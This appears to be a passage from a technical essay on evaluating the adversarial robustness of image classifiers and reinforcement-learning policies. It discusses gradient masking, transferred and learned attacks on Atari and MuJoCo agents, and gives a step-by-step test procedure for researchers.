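The policy-gradient network's gain over the supervised one on CIFAR-10 almost disappeared under the first attack in AutoAttack (16.71% against 15.42%). Zou and colleagues attribute this to AutoAttack's adaptive methods. But the supervised network did better under this attack than under plain PGD, and both results are close to those for ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255. AutoAttack probably ran with an ℓ∞ limit, in which case the sign steps may explain the change.

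Combining policy-gradient training with adversarial training gave a gain on CIFAR-10 that held under stronger tests. This network scored 36.27% under the same AutoAttack component, compared with 24.87% for supervised adversarial training. Against perturbations from the supervised network, it scored 30.88%, compared with 9.53%. On CIFAR-100, the supervised version did slightly better under that AutoAttack component, at 19.02% to 17.95%. The policy-gradient networks trained for 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100, so longer training may account for some of the differences.

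### What would carry over to control?

These classifiers are very different from agents that play games or move robots, and their training is closer to supervised learning than the name suggests. Only correct guesses earn a reward and update the network, and the update is the same as with ordinary cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the program picks the correct class with probability 0.05 + 0.5p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. The method therefore amounts to supervised learning that skips some images at random, more often those with a low p. In most control tasks, the reward doesn't identify the correct action so directly.

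The percentage of decisions an attack changes means something different for a policy than for a classifier. When a classifier gets an image wrong, it loses the whole reward for that image, but the next image is unaffected. Schott and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning the effects of perturbations compound along a trajectory. If an attack changed 44% of an agent's decisions independently, the agent would get through ten decisions unaffected only 0.3% of the time. But many of the changed actions might not reduce the reward.

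The warning about evaluation still applies to reinforcement-learning policies. A training method can degrade the gradients an attacker uses without removing the perturbations that harm the policy. A single gradient attack may therefore rank policies trained by different methods according to how well the attack worked, not how robust they are. A3C and PPO also use policy gradients, so a transferred attack is worth running on policies they train, although Zou and colleagues did not test any control agents.

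### Transferred attacks on Atari agents

Huang and colleagues' 2017 transfer experiments provide some early evidence. They tested every pairing of their best policies for each game. Attacks transferred between policies trained with the same algorithm did less damage than direct attacks, and attacks transferred between different algorithms did even less. This is the order we would expect if gradients are useful. One of the checks for gradient masking in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) is whether direct attacks beat attacks transferred from a similar substitute model.

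With the ℓ1 norm, attacks transferred between algorithms were nearly as effective as direct attacks in most cases. This is probably because some ℓ1 perturbations add something meaningful to the image, such as a fake ball in Pong, which should mislead any policy that follows the ball.

The A3C and TRPO agents resisted direct attacks better than the DQNs did. If masking had been the main reason, perturbations computed on other policies should have hurt these agents more than direct attacks did, but they generally did less damage. Masking is still possible, because both kinds of attack may have missed the same perturbations. All the policies also shared one network architecture, which made transfer easier than it would be for an attacker who had to guess it.

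When perturbations computed on one agent fail against another, this is weak evidence that the second agent is robust, particularly if it has a defence. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mapped the pixels to which Atari agents were most sensitive over many frames. Agents trained to resist perturbations were still sensitive, but in different parts of the screen from ordinary agents. Perturbations computed on an ordinary agent might therefore miss the pixels to which a robustly trained agent is most sensitive. In two of the three games she compared, the size of the gradient also varied much more from frame to frame for the robustly trained agents, so testing only a few frames could miss those where the agents are most fragile. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* reports that Korkmaz's 2023 work found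 robust agents vulnerable to perturbations that don't depend on the policy.

### How many adversaries are enough?

A learned attack can also fail because its training went badly. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues measured how much the training settings matter. They attacked PPO agents for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, whose networks had two hidden layers of 64 units. They trained PA-AD against agents from six defences, using 432 combinations of settings for each, such as learning rates and the activation function.

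For each defence, they took the strongest 5% of the combinations, or about 22, and compared these sets by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of combinations two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Two sets of 22 that share four combinations would score 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities were low, so the settings that work best against one defence are usually not the best against another. A new defence can therefore look robust only because researchers tested it with a short list of attackers tuned on an older one.

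The full evaluation used 2,328 trained attackers per agent: 1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 Robust Sarsa. Earlier papers had used between 30 and 216. Some defended agents' rewards collapsed under attack. On HalfCheetah, an agent trained with the WocaR defence earned a reward of 5,666 without an attack but −89 under the strongest attacker.

Robust Sarsa was the strongest attack in ten of the 18 combinations of task and defence, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in only one. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* had found PA-AD strongest against half of its 20 agents. Tuning or the code may explain the difference. One of Andam and colleagues' formulas for PA-AD's gradient step leaves out the target action, although this could be a misprint.

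The choice of score also changed the ranking of the defences when Andam and colleagues compared five agents under the 432 PA-AD attackers. The mean and median returns favoured an agent that some attackers ruined, while the minimum favoured one that no attacker ruined. The minimum is the better guide to robustness, because a real attacker would use the settings that work, and badly trained adversaries raise the mean return without making the agent safer.

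They also recommend conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return under the worst few percent of attackers. On Walker2d, their own defence, Advis, was ahead when they averaged over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but an older defence, SA-Reg, was ahead when they included more. Their scores still leave out some failures, because for each attacker they report the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the episodes. An attack that ruined one episode in five might hardly affect it.

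Testing the six defences this thoroughly took about 8,292 CPU-hours per task. In a second study with the same number of attackers, Andam and colleagues needed about 11,056 CPU-hours per task for eight methods. Evaluators with less compute can try settings at random. With up to 56 random combinations of settings for Robust Sarsa, the attacks approached the strongest ones from the full grid but never beat them.

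### A test procedure for one policy

The steps below start with checks that need little compute. An evaluator should first save about a thousand observations from unattacked episodes, then use the same observations, norm, budget and input range in steps 2 to 7. An observation counts as vulnerable if any attack changes the preferred action or, for continuous actions, moves the action further than a threshold the evaluator sets. The evaluator then runs the most successful attacks over full episodes to measure the return, and can stop if one of them ruins the policy's performance.

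1. **Check that the policy responds to its input.** Count the different actions it takes across the saved observations, and confirm that the network really receives the altered values during an attack. This detects a constant policy and software that discards the perturbation.

2. **Count zero gradients.** Record how often the gradient is exactly zero and how large each perturbation is. This detects a loss computed from the argmax, complete saturation, inactive units, and an action-distance loss that starts at the clean observation. To detect gradients that are nonzero but wrong, move a few inputs slightly and check that the difference between the top two logits changes as the gradient predicts.

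3. **Sweep the attack temperature.** Set T to 0.1, 1 and 10 times the action gap at each observation, and add more extreme values if the results are still changing. This detects softmax saturation and a poor division of weight among the rival actions. A policy with continuous actions has no softmax over actions, so skip this step.

4. **Try each rival action.** Attack the difference between each rival's logit and the preferred action's logit. This detects cases where no single temperature works, and attacks that only swap an action for its duplicate. For continuous actions, target the highest and lowest value of each action coordinate.

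5. **Add random starts and more steps.** Use at least ten starts, and make the steps long enough to cross the allowed range. Keep adding steps until the result stops improving; Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. This detects kinks, sharp curvature, zero gradients at the clean observation and steps that were too short.

6. **Compare with noise and gradient-free search.** With ten inputs or fewer, test every corner of an ℓ∞ budget. With images, use a method such as SPSA. This can detect masking whatever its cause, because these searches don't use the network's gradients. If they find damaging perturbations that the earlier steps missed, return to those steps and look for the fault.

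7. **Transfer perturbations from other policies.** Train substitutes with a different random seed and with a different algorithm. If the victim has a defence, train at least one substitute with the same defence. This detects masking that is peculiar to the victim's network, as in the classifiers of Zou and colleagues.

8. **Train an adversary.** This detects attacks that changed the wrong actions or chose the wrong moments. It matters most for policies trained to keep their actions stable under perturbation, since *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that earlier policies of this kind were not robust enough against stronger attacks. Robust Sarsa is a good place to start, because it trains only a critic. Try dozens of settings, then run the most damaging adversary again on new episodes, because the lowest of many noisy averages is partly luck. Report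 that return along with the number of adversaries trained.
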